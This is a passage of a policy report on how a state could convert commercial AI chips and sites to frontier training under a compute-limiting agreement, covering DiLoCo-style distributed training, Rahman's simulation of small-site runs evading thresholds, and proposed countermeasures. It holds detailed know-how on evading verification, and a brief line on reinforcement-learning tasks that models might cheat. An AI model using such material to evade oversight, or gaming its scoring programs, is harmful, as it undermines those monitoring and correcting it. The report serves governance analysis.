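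Whether a chip can train a model also depends on the number formats it supports. An 8-bit integer can have only 256 values, and training often changes a weight by far less than one step on that scale, so rounding would erase the change. Developers can do much of the multiplication in 8-bit floating-point numbers, but the chip must keep the running totals more precisely. Finally, training needs fast links between chips.

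| Chip | Main work | Suitability for frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia data-center GPUs | Training and inference | Good; the surrounding network is the usual constraint |
| Google TPUs | Training and inference | Good, with software and engineers suited to TPUs |
| Amazon Trainium | Training and inference | Good, with the same condition |
| Meta's MTIA | Ranking posts and advertisements | Poor, because Meta optimized it for ranking |
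| Groq's chips | Very fast inference | Very poor, because each chip has so little memory |
| Cerebras's wafer-sized chips | Inference and some training | Possible, but few systems exist |

Groq's first chip is the extreme case, with about 230 megabytes of memory. An operator would need around 600 of them to serve the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits and nearly 4,900 to hold it for training.

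The three most common chip families do not have this problem. Anthropic says it trains and runs Claude on Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium may have supplied more than half of the company's computing capacity at the end of 2025. But moving work between these chips is difficult. Meta deploys five or six types of hardware a year and finds that the variety leaves machines underused, because engineers may have to rewrite low-level software for each type. A government that collected half a million chips of four different designs would probably do better to give each design its own task than to train one model on all of them.

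Chips built only for inference haven't yet made much difference to the stock of chips that could be converted to training. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts the chips named in AI research papers and projects 264 mentions for Groq and 242 for Cerebras in 2026, out of more than 49,000. Air Street, an investor, acknowledges that research papers are a poor guide to private data centers. But Epoch AI's count of operating chips leaves out Groq, Cerebras and Meta's own designs, so these chips don't inflate the number that a state could convert.

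Inference clusters could become harder to convert to training. OpenAI has contracted for 10 gigawatts of custom chips from Broadcom, more than five times the power of its entire fleet at the end of 2025, but by mid-2026 the chips had not shipped in volume. If they turn out to be bad at training, a large part of OpenAI's future capacity will be hard to convert. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference, in which a model works through long tasks with tools, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw 8-bit computing grew 2.6-fold. The world's stock of chips can therefore do more agentic inference per unit of raw computing than it could a year earlier. That doesn't make it worse at training, since more memory and faster links help with both.

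A chip that trains badly is also different from an inference-only chip, which can't train at all. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists inference-only chips among the verification tools that governments would have to start developing early if they wanted to use them.

### Reinforcement learning on inference clusters

So far, conversion has meant preparing a site for pretraining. Reinforcement learning requires much less conversion, because an inference cluster can produce the attempts the model learns from.

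By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains once on every attempt the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. It takes up a much larger share of chip time, because a model generates its tokens one after another and the chips spend most of that time fetching weights from memory. Suppose the chips run at 5 percent of peak speed during generation and 40 percent during training. Generation then takes 40 units of chip time (2/0.05) for every 15 spent on training (6/0.40), or 73 percent of the total. If the developer discards half of the attempts because training on them would not improve the model, the share rises to 84 percent. Scoring the attempts with a second model would add more inference.

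With the first set of assumptions, a reinforcement learning project on 100,000 chips would need only about 27,000 in a fully connected training cluster. The other 73,000 could stay as they are, but they would stop serving customers. They would not need very fast links to the training cluster, because the attempts are mostly text and the updated weights can be sent fairly quickly. At 25 gigabits per second, sending the 140 gigabytes of weights for a 70-billion-parameter model takes 45 seconds, and sending the weights for a trillion-parameter model takes about 11 minutes. The inference chips would sometimes use slightly old weights, which makes the learning less reliable if the delay grows. Still, this is a much easier way to use distant sites than pretraining one model across all of them.

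DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, is an encouraging example for a state trying to build a capable model this way. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* puts its training at about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and notes that it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. But R1 only caught up with the frontier, and DeepSeek started from a strong existing model, V3, which accounted for most of that computation.

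A state would also need a good base model. The United States could turn to the companies that trained the latest ones. A state without access to those models' weights would have to start from a model with published weights. In October 2026, the best of these trailed the closed models in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI.

### Synthetic data and longer reasoning

An inference cluster can also generate training data. Without conversion, the example site could use a 70-billion-parameter model to generate 15 trillion tokens in about 20 days at 5 percent utilization. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's usable stock of text is around 300 trillion tokens, so the site could generate enough text. The problem is quality, because a model trained on another model's output also learns that model's mistakes and usually ends up no better than it. The exceptions are mainly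 in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers and the developer can keep only the correct ones.

Synthetic data complicates a training limit because producing it is ordinary inference. A state could build up a stock while the agreement was in force, then begin training with the data already prepared.

The remaining option is to give an existing model more computation for each task, without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Caputo warned in early 2025 that this would weaken laws tied to the size of pretraining runs. Caparelli Piochi reports that a small model with extended reasoning can outperform one 14 times larger at its standard setting, but the result depends on the task. If a model solves a problem on 5 percent of its attempts, 100 independent attempts give a 99.4 percent chance of at least one success.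 If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 100 attempts give a 1 percent chance. Someone also has to recognize the right answer. Extra computation therefore makes a model more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do, but helps little with tasks well beyond its ability.

None of these methods fully replaces a new pretraining run. A state would still need one to build a substantially larger model or adopt a different basic design, and pretraining is the usual way to give a model broad knowledge of recent events. But to move somewhat past the current frontier, a state might only need reinforcement learning on a model it already had. Most of its chips could then stay in their inference configuration, and perhaps a quarter would need the months of rewiring.

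### What the displaced service is worth

Using an inference cluster for training means giving up the rent its chips would earn from customers. Google is paying SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 Nvidia chips, or roughly $8,400 per chip per month, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google*. At that rate, the 24,576-chip site earns $206 million a month. This is a high estimate, because Google's chips are probably newer and faster than H100s and it wanted them at short notice. Epoch AI's assumed price for 2024, about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, gives $35 million a month. The 118-day run would displace between about $135 million and $800 million in rent, plus whatever the site lost during rewiring and testing.

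A tenant that switches rented compute from inference to training still pays the rent and also loses the inference sales. Mirae Asset's analysis of the Colossus deal uses an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that inference compute brings in about three times its cost. On that basis, one training run could mean $400 million to $2.4 billion in lost sales, which a large state could easily afford.

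Moving the customers elsewhere would be harder. Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth but grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), and had to restrict how much customers could use Claude. When it secured Colossus 1, it doubled one of the main limits for paying users and lifted another at peak hours. Converting a site of that size to training would presumably bring such limits back. OpenAI's inference chips serve around a billion people, so converting all of those chips would cause an interruption that no government could hide.

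## Training one model across many commercial sites

A converted site with 24,576 H100s would need almost four months for a run of 10^26 FLOP. A state that wanted a larger model, or the same model sooner, would have to combine several sites. A rebuild could use much of the civilian stock at once if those sites can train one model over their existing links, but it could take far longer if they need new cable between cities. Whether the existing links are enough depends mainly on how often the sites have to exchange results, and researchers have found ways to do this hundreds of times less often.

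### Ordinary training across sites

The simplest way to divide a training run is by data. In data-parallel training, every site holds a complete copy of the model and works on its own share of each batch of text. Each site calculates a gradient, a list with one number per parameter showing how to correct that parameter. The sites then average their gradients and apply the same correction, so all the copies stay identical. This cycle is called a step. No site can begin the next step until it has the average, so a slow link or a broken machine anywhere delays every site.

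The gradients of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each (16-bit form). If a training step takes ten seconds, each site must send about 20 gigabytes (160 gigabits) per second and receive as much, even if it can send continuously throughout the step. If most of the data is ready only at the end of the step, the link must be much faster or the chips will stand idle.

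### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, lets each site work alone for many steps. Researchers at Google DeepMind published it in 2023. With M sites and H steps between exchanges, it works like this:

1. All sites start from the same weights, θ_old.
2. Each site trains its own copy for H steps on its own data with an ordinary optimizer, the program that turns gradients into changes to the weights.
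3. Each site subtracts its new weights, θ_m, from the starting weights. The difference is the total change it has made in H steps.
4. The sites average their differences.
5. A second program, the outer optimizer, uses this average to update the starting weights. Every site then continues from the result.

In symbols:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

DiLoCo's outer optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and adds momentum. Momentum keeps a running record of earlier updates and moves the model further in directions where they agree. This produces a much better model than simply subtracting Δ, which would give the average of the M models.

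DiLoCo cuts the total traffic by a factor of H, but the sites still move the full 200 gigabytes at each exchange, which takes 83 minutes over a link of 320 megabits per second. If H is 500 and a step takes ten seconds, the training between exchanges also takes 83 minutes, so sites that waited for the transfer would be idle half the time. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, avoids most of this waiting. It divides the model into fragments, exchanges them at different steps, and lets the sites continue training while a fragment is in transit. The updates arrive a few steps late, which does little harm if the delay is short.

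Compression reduces the traffic further. The sites can round each number to a few bits or send only the largest changes. Each site saves what it left out and adds it to its next update, which limits the damage to training.

| Method for the 100-billion-parameter model | Data per exchange | Time between exchanges | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 200 GB | 10 seconds | 20 GB/s (160 Gbit/s) |
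| Exchange every 500 steps | 200 GB | 83 minutes | 40 MB/s (320 Mbit/s) |
| The same, with 100-fold compression | 2 GB | 83 minutes | 0.4 MB/s (3.2 Mbit/s) |

An ordinary office internet connection can carry the last of these rates. But the table covers only traffic, and training this way also changes the resulting model.

### What it costs in quality

Between exchanges, the copies train on different text, so their weights diverge. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that the longer the copies train without an exchange, the less their averaged update resembles the one that closely synchronized training would have produced. Adding more copies makes this worse.

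The most systematic measurements come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using both ordinary data-parallel training and DiLoCo with one, two, four or eight copies that synchronized every 30 steps. They searched for the best settings at each size and used the results to predict good settings for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters. The table shows the difference in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, between DiLoCo and data-parallel training.

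| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Training with two copies of the model did not increase the loss at the larger sizes. The increases with eight copies were small percentages, but they matter because loss falls slowly as models grow. In this study, doubling the computation lowers the loss by only about 3 percent, so an increase of 1.1 percent cancels the benefit of about a quarter more computation. The increase was generally smaller for larger models, but with four copies it stopped shrinking between 2.4 and 10 billion parameters, possibly because the study used predicted settings for the largest models.

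Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth that much larger models would need. For a model with 405 billion parameters and 26-second steps, ordinary training needs 126.5 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time. Exchanging every 100 steps reduces this to 2 gigabits per second.

DiLoCo and its streaming version still require every site to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program waits for a minimum number of groups (one in most tests), then allows a short grace period for others to join. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that drops out misses some updates and catches up later.

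To test this, the researchers trained a model with 5 billion parameters while simulating failures in a fleet of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year. The new method kept 88 percent of the simulated fleet's time productive, compared with 58 percent for data-parallel training, even though data-parallel training could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Models trained with the two methods scored almost the same on text benchmarks (69.8 and 69.7). The experiments actually used thousands of chips, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters.

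Two other tests are closer to what a government would face in combining commercial sites. One used two generations of Google's TPU chips that differed in speed by up to 18 percent. The model did about as well as one trained with every group of chips waiting for the slowest. Similar methods might help a state use a mixed site such as Colossus 1. In the other test, extra groups joined and left to simulate capacity becoming free at night. This shortened training by up to 38 percent, compared with 20 percent for the ordinary method. Demand for commercial inference also varies over the day, so a state might train on spare capacity without closing a service completely. However, the models in both tests had only 2 billion parameters.

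Outside simulation, Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four U.S. regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The company describes this speed as relatively achievable with existing connections between data centers.

### Covenant-72B

The largest published run of this kind as of May 2026, *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. The machines were connected over the internet, and their owners could join and leave as they liked. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so each machine would have been slightly above the draft agreement's registration threshold.

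The participants trained for 20 minutes, or 30 steps, and then spent 70 seconds on average exchanging updates, so their chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time. Utilization usually means the share of peak speed that a chip reaches, and the reported batch size implies that this was about a quarter at 16-bit precision, even while the chips were computing. At the reported pace, the full run would take around 80 days.

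Compression kept the exchanges short. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This made an update 146 times smaller than it would be at 32 bits per value, or 73 times smaller than the 16-bit gradients in the earlier example. Each update was still about 2 gigabytes, and every participant had to download everyone else's. Downloading 19 updates in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits per second. Lidin and colleagues report a limit of 500 megabits per second for each node, which is hard to reconcile with that rate unless the limit applied to each chip. A household connection would probably have been much too slow.

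Covenant-72B scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, while Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 65.6 after training on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 and Llama-2-70B scored 84.3. The models learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distributed training. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, half of the draft agreement's upper threshold and one-seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 took. The run is good evidence that the method works at this size, but a frontier run would be hundreds of times larger.

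### Linking a few large data centers

A government with authority over the big cloud companies would have a few very large sites with good connections between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, examines an extreme design that would spare companies from finding 10 gigawatts of electricity in one place. It has 23 data centers next to underused gas power plants in the eastern United States, linked by a 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber-optic cable. The data centers would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia chips, equivalent to more than 9 million H100s, which is not far below the 11.5 million estimated for the whole country at the end of 2025.

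The sites would use ordinary data-parallel training and exchange gradients at every step, so the model would lose no quality. Epoch AI checks whether this is fast enough for a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the size of the one that produced xAI's Grok 4:

1. The model has 72 trillion parameters and learns from 2,000 trillion tokens. The largest batch that is still efficient would be about 1.1 billion tokens, which means about 1.8 million steps.
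2. To finish in 100 days, each step can take 4.8 seconds.
3. The gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (a petabit is a million gigabits). Links of 6 petabits per second can carry this in 190 milliseconds.
4. Light needs another 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber.

Each exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, or less than 5 percent of a step, so the run takes at most 105 days instead of 100. The network would cost $410 million ($290 million to lay the fiber and $120 million for switches), which is small compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the servers.

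But the network does not exist. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The calculation also assumes new data centers and dedicated fiber, and Epoch AI expects permits for building across state lines to be complicated. The calculation shows that distance does not physically prevent an enormous training run, but it does not estimate how quickly a country could link its existing data centers.

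With DiLoCo, a state might not need new cable between sites. Suppose it joins four sites, each with 24,576 H100s, to train a trillion-parameter model. Each 16-bit update would be 2 terabytes. If the sites exchange updates every 30 steps, at ten seconds a step, and keep training during the transfer, each needs an average of about 53 gigabits per second. One standard channel on a long-distance fiber carries 800. If the 0.3 percent loss for four copies holds at this size, the four sites would need about 6 percent more computation and would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in roughly 31 days, against 118 for one site. This is an extrapolation from a model one-hundredth as large. Some sites would also still need months of rewiring inside the building.

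Large American companies already have experience with training across data centers. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighboring data center buildings, and Epoch AI reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across multiple campuses. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said Microsoft had signed fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centers. Companies still prefer one large campus where they can get the power, because long links add points of failure and make the engineering harder. A state that has to use existing buildings has less choice. China's largest sites are much smaller than the American ones, so it would probably benefit more from combining them.

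Linking data centers does not make them less visible. Foreign governments know where the largest ones are, and under the draft agreement each would have inspectors or cameras. A covert run across four of them would have to escape notice at all four rather than just one. Linking large data centers is therefore mainly useful in an open rebuild, when speed matters more than secrecy.

### Many small sites

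The opposite case is an actor with hundreds or thousands of small sites and ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reviewed more than 100 papers and found that training runs over the internet had become 600,000 times larger since 2020, growing about 20-fold a year while frontier runs grew fivefold. Internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs and would need five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued.

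The review found no technical barrier to training over the internet at frontier scale, but training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI calculates from measurements by Charles and colleagues that going from one copy of the model to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute. If the same trend continued to 10,000 copies, a run would need six times as much computation as a centralized one.

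Epoch AI thinks independent developers are unlikely to assemble frontier-scale compute this way before 2030. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, enough for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The forecast is less reassuring about governments, because a state with authority over its cloud companies already has the chips.

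Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over small sites. To train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to generate attempts. These machines used 80 percent of the total compute, four times as much as the machines that trained the model on those attempts. That share is close to the one calculated earlier for converted inference clusters.

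Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines whether someone could use small sites to break a training limit. Rahman works at the same institute as Scher and colleagues and tests their draft agreement, under which such a run would be illegal but difficult to detect. Rahman simulates training across sites of no more than 16 H100-equivalents each, with internet links of 100 megabits per second, for up to 740 days. The time limit is long because Rahman assumes the agreement has slowed progress in chips and software. At recent rates of progress, a run longer than about four and a half months would be overtaken by one that started later with better equipment.

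The simulator multiplies the computation that the chips perform by several factors between 0 and 1:

quality-adjusted FLOP = FLOP performed × η × χ

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

- η_H is the penalty for long intervals between exchanges. For a model with 250 billion parameters and 50 steps between exchanges, it is about 0.91.
- η_comp is the penalty for compression. Rahman sets it at 0.99 for 150-fold compression, mainly because of the results of Covenant-72B.
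- η_rep covers the drift between copies that learn from different data. It ranges from 0.15 to 0.90 and is usually the largest loss.
- η_act applies only if several sites share one copy of the model and have to send each other intermediate results.
- χ adjusts for the size of the model. A small site has too little memory for a large model, so the operator trains a small one on far more text than is efficient.

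The table gives the cheapest arrangement the simulator found for each target. The targets count computation after η but before χ.

| Target | Sites | η | Quality-adjusted FLOP | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the draft's upper threshold) | 2 | 0.80 | 1.3 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24) | 7 | 0.60 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 0.37 | 6.4 × 10^24 | $31 million |
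| GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) | 101 | 0.26 | 7.8 × 10^24 | $91 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8 × 10^25) | 625 | 0.15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $441 million |
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10^25) | 2,880 | 0.42 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 0.39 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $3.8 billion |

(The two largest arrangements have a higher η because they use a different layout, in which pairs of sites share a copy of the model and exchange updates every three steps.)

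Even one site with 16 H100s could cross the draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about two years. Rahman's result is a serious problem for a rule meant to stop every run above that threshold, but a state that wants to rebuild frontier AI needs much more compute than that.

Small sites are very inefficient at that scale. The most expensive operation in the table uses about 75,000 H100s for two years, yet its model is only as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took. A single site with 24,576 H100s could do that run in 25 days, so the distributed operation gets about one-ninetieth as much done per chip per day. A state that controls large data centers would accept that loss only if it valued secrecy very highly, since linking four of those centers might reduce efficiency by only a few percent.

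Rahman nevertheless concludes that distributed training could produce models as capable as the current frontier. One argument for this is that χ is too harsh, because developers often train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run. That is reasonable for moderate amounts of extra text, but in the largest operation the model is trained on around 200 trillion tokens. This is 51 times the efficient amount and, by Caputo's estimate, two-thirds of the world's usable text. Rahman acknowledges that the simulator assumes the operator never runs out of fresh data.

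The simulator's results also depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. For a 2,000-site operation with eight sites sharing each copy, a more cautious value for η_act would roughly halve the quality-adjusted compute. The rule that converts loss into FLOP comes from runs no larger than 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and its error could go in either direction. Rahman considers it well established that small sites can cross existing and proposed thresholds, but treats the exact figures above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain.

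### Rahman's remedies

The draft agreement measures a cluster only by its speed. Nvidia's older A100 chip is slower than the H100 but has as much memory, so 50 A100s stay under the limit of 16 H100-equivalents while holding 4,000 gigabytes, compared with 1,280 for 16 H100s. With more memory, a site can train a larger model and waste less of its computation. Rahman therefore proposes also requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory built into AI chips.

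This would reduce the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An operator would need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run would rise by roughly half. Ordinary research workstations and single eight-chip servers would stay exempt. The rule would not affect the two-site run in the cost table, because each of those sites has exactly 1,280 gigabytes. It would make large violations more expensive and easier to notice, but governments would need other measures for runs just above the threshold.

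Rahman rates six countermeasures by judgment, with separate ratings for private groups and states.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
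| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Limiting bandwidth would make training across many sites much more expensive. In the simulator, the hardware for a 10^25 FLOP run costs $31 million at 100 megabits per second and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second. But a government would have to slow down everyone's internet to impose such a limit.

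A registry works well because distributed training takes more chips than a central cluster would, so more of them would have to be missing from the records. Chips that can prove their location would make the registry much stronger. Current chips lack this function and owners usually can't add it later, so the gap will last as long as today's chips stay in use.

Whistleblowers are a bigger threat to an operation with hundreds of sites than to one with a single site, because many more people buy, install and repair the equipment. Rahman suggests rewards like those of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The rating is low because such a program has little reach inside a foreign state's own project.

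The precedent for inspections is an arrangement that let the United States and Russia each make 18 short-notice visits a year to the other's nuclear sites. Inspectors who find one small site may learn enough to find the others. They should visit suspected sites at the same time, because a run that uses methods like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue after losing a few sites. Rahman would add ordinary financial investigation, because private buyers can't easily spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI chips without leaving records.

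## Engineers and know-how

Once a state has connected its chips, it still needs people who can choose the settings for a training run and diagnose failures. Under a training limit, engineers who had done this at frontier scale would keep working on products and inference, but they would get no more practice at the largest runs. A halt of a year or two would probably do little harm to their skills. After ten or fifteen years, a state might have plenty of chips but few people who had recently trained anything large.

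### What a frontier run demands

In the 2026 essay *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading AI company, writes that there is no formula for success at the frontier. Teams choose some settings on a hunch, train a series of small models, and trust that the trend across them will hold at full size. A training run that looks ordinary can still give disappointing results, and staff then have to examine it closely to find out why.

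The table covers the main skills. Nobody has measured how fast these skills fade, so the ratings are judgments based on what the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would permit.

| Skill | What it involves | Practice under a training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale systems work | Keeping thousands of chips working on one job and restarting it after faults | Partial: inference teams repair machines daily, but mostly run small independent groups of chips |
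| Data preparation | Collecting, filtering and mixing trillions of tokens | Partial: product teams clean smaller datasets, but can't test a mixture at full scale |
| Training stability | Choosing learning rates and number formats, and noticing early that a run is going wrong | Weak: only small runs |
| Reinforcement learning | Writing tasks and scoring programs that a model can't easily cheat | Fair: companies need similar tasks to test their products, and small runs remain legal |
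| Evaluation | Measuring what a model can do | Good: companies test every change to a product |

The permitted runs would give engineers little practice in handling server failures. The earlier example of a converted site assumed that each eight-chip server fails once in three years and that the chips reach 40 percent utilization. On those assumptions, staff would deal with about three server failures in a run of 10^24 FLOP, the largest that the draft normally allows, compared with about 330 in a run of 10^26 FLOP. The size of the cluster doesn't change these figures, because a larger cluster has more failures per day but finishes sooner. Engineers on exempted projects, such as self-driving vehicles, might get more practice.

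### How many people it takes

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the 2,708 people credited on six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 544 for three Chinese models together. They raised the total to 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't publish enough detail.

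They also say that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. This is a common belief in the industry rather than a count. They support it with a 2025 interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large amount of compute to develop a frontier model.

| Estimate | Basis | Quality |
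|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 technical staff at top companies | Names credited on six models, then rounded up | Rough count |
| Hundreds of critical people | Common belief and one executive's remark | Informed opinion |
| Without the top 500, algorithms would improve at about 33 percent of the current rate | One researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Self-described gut estimate |
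| About 70,000 people at top AI conferences | Estimated attendance | Usable count, but far too broad a group |

The guess about the top 500 concerns new ideas, but a state that only wanted to match the last frontier model could mostly reuse old ones. It would need fewer inventors and more people who had kept a large training run going. The credits for DeepSeek-V3 list 199 people, so a team of a few hundred is probably enough if it includes the right specialists. Credits are an uncertain guide, though, because companies differ in whom they list.

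A group this small makes a rebuild easier to staff but also easier to obstruct, because both a ministry and a foreign intelligence service could list the people needed by name.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people can use but can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing a nuclear weapon depends on it. Unused skills decay, and if designers stopped working and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would eventually be lost. Later designers would still have the documents but would have to reinvent much of the work. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought the world could uninvent nuclear weapons in this limited sense.

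A chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* gives a fuller account of their evidence. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could probably solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. Within three years, the laboratory he directed at Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000. Much of the unexpected work was practical, such as molding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

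MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former employees of nuclear weapons laboratories. New designers needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. Another designer had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design and found it impossible.

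Other countries' nuclear weapons programs suggest that documents alone don't save much time. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but took four years to build its copy, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, although more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq bought specialized furnaces, presses and software from abroad and still had no bomb in 1991, after some 15 years. Its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people.

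MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Some of their interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear tests and so had a reason to stress judgment that only testing could maintain. The Soviet and British programs also had to produce plutonium, so their dates don't show how long the design work took. Later builders knew that a bomb was possible, which let them skip some false starts. A civilian nuclear industry can also supply some of the missing skills, as commercial AI work would for a frontier rebuild.

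The American nuclear weapons laboratories stopped testing in 1992 but kept their designers. Gusterson (2005) describes how those who stayed tried to train successors through simulations. Even a new epoxy in an old warhead could alarm a design team. An AI company that only served old models might similarly end up with staff who could maintain a model but had never made one.

Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that disarmament becomes hard to reverse when a country dismantles the whole system behind its weapons, including the institutions and the tacit knowledge. A training limit that leaves the AI companies, their equipment and most of their engineers in place would dismantle little of the equivalent system for AI, so engineers would lose their skills only slowly.

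### Published methods and stored code

AI know-how is probably easier to preserve than weapons design. Two bombs built from the same drawing can differ because the materials or the workers have changed. An AI company can store the exact program that trained its last model, along with the settings, the logs and copies of the model from different stages of training. Its engineers can test their understanding on a small model within hours and record almost any value inside it. Bomb designers can't put instruments where they most want measurements, because the bomb would no longer work.

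The stored code contains the choices that worked, but often not the reasons for them or the alternatives that failed. It may also depend on a particular chip and network. jhallard notes that a rival company would know immediately how to use extra chips, but might struggle to adopt another company's algorithms if they were designed for a different kind of model. The draft agreement would unintentionally reduce the hardware problem over time, because it bans research into more efficient AI chips. A program written before the halt might therefore still suit the machines on sale ten years later.

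MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that the knowledge would vanish after perhaps two generations without design work. Few people expect an AI halt to last that long, but a state could lose access to much of its experienced staff sooner. Suppose it starts with 500 people, trains no replacements, and each year loses an illustrative 15 percent of the remaining group as people retire, emigrate or become too out of practice to help. It would have about 220 left after five years and 100 after ten. At that rate, the state could still assemble a core team after a decade, but it would have little choice of members.

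### AI systems as a substitute for researchers

Unlike nuclear weapons laboratories, AI companies increasingly have tools that can do their engineers' work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. Anthropic said in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Both figures are the company's own, and it used its own models to rate who led the work.

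OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has built an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

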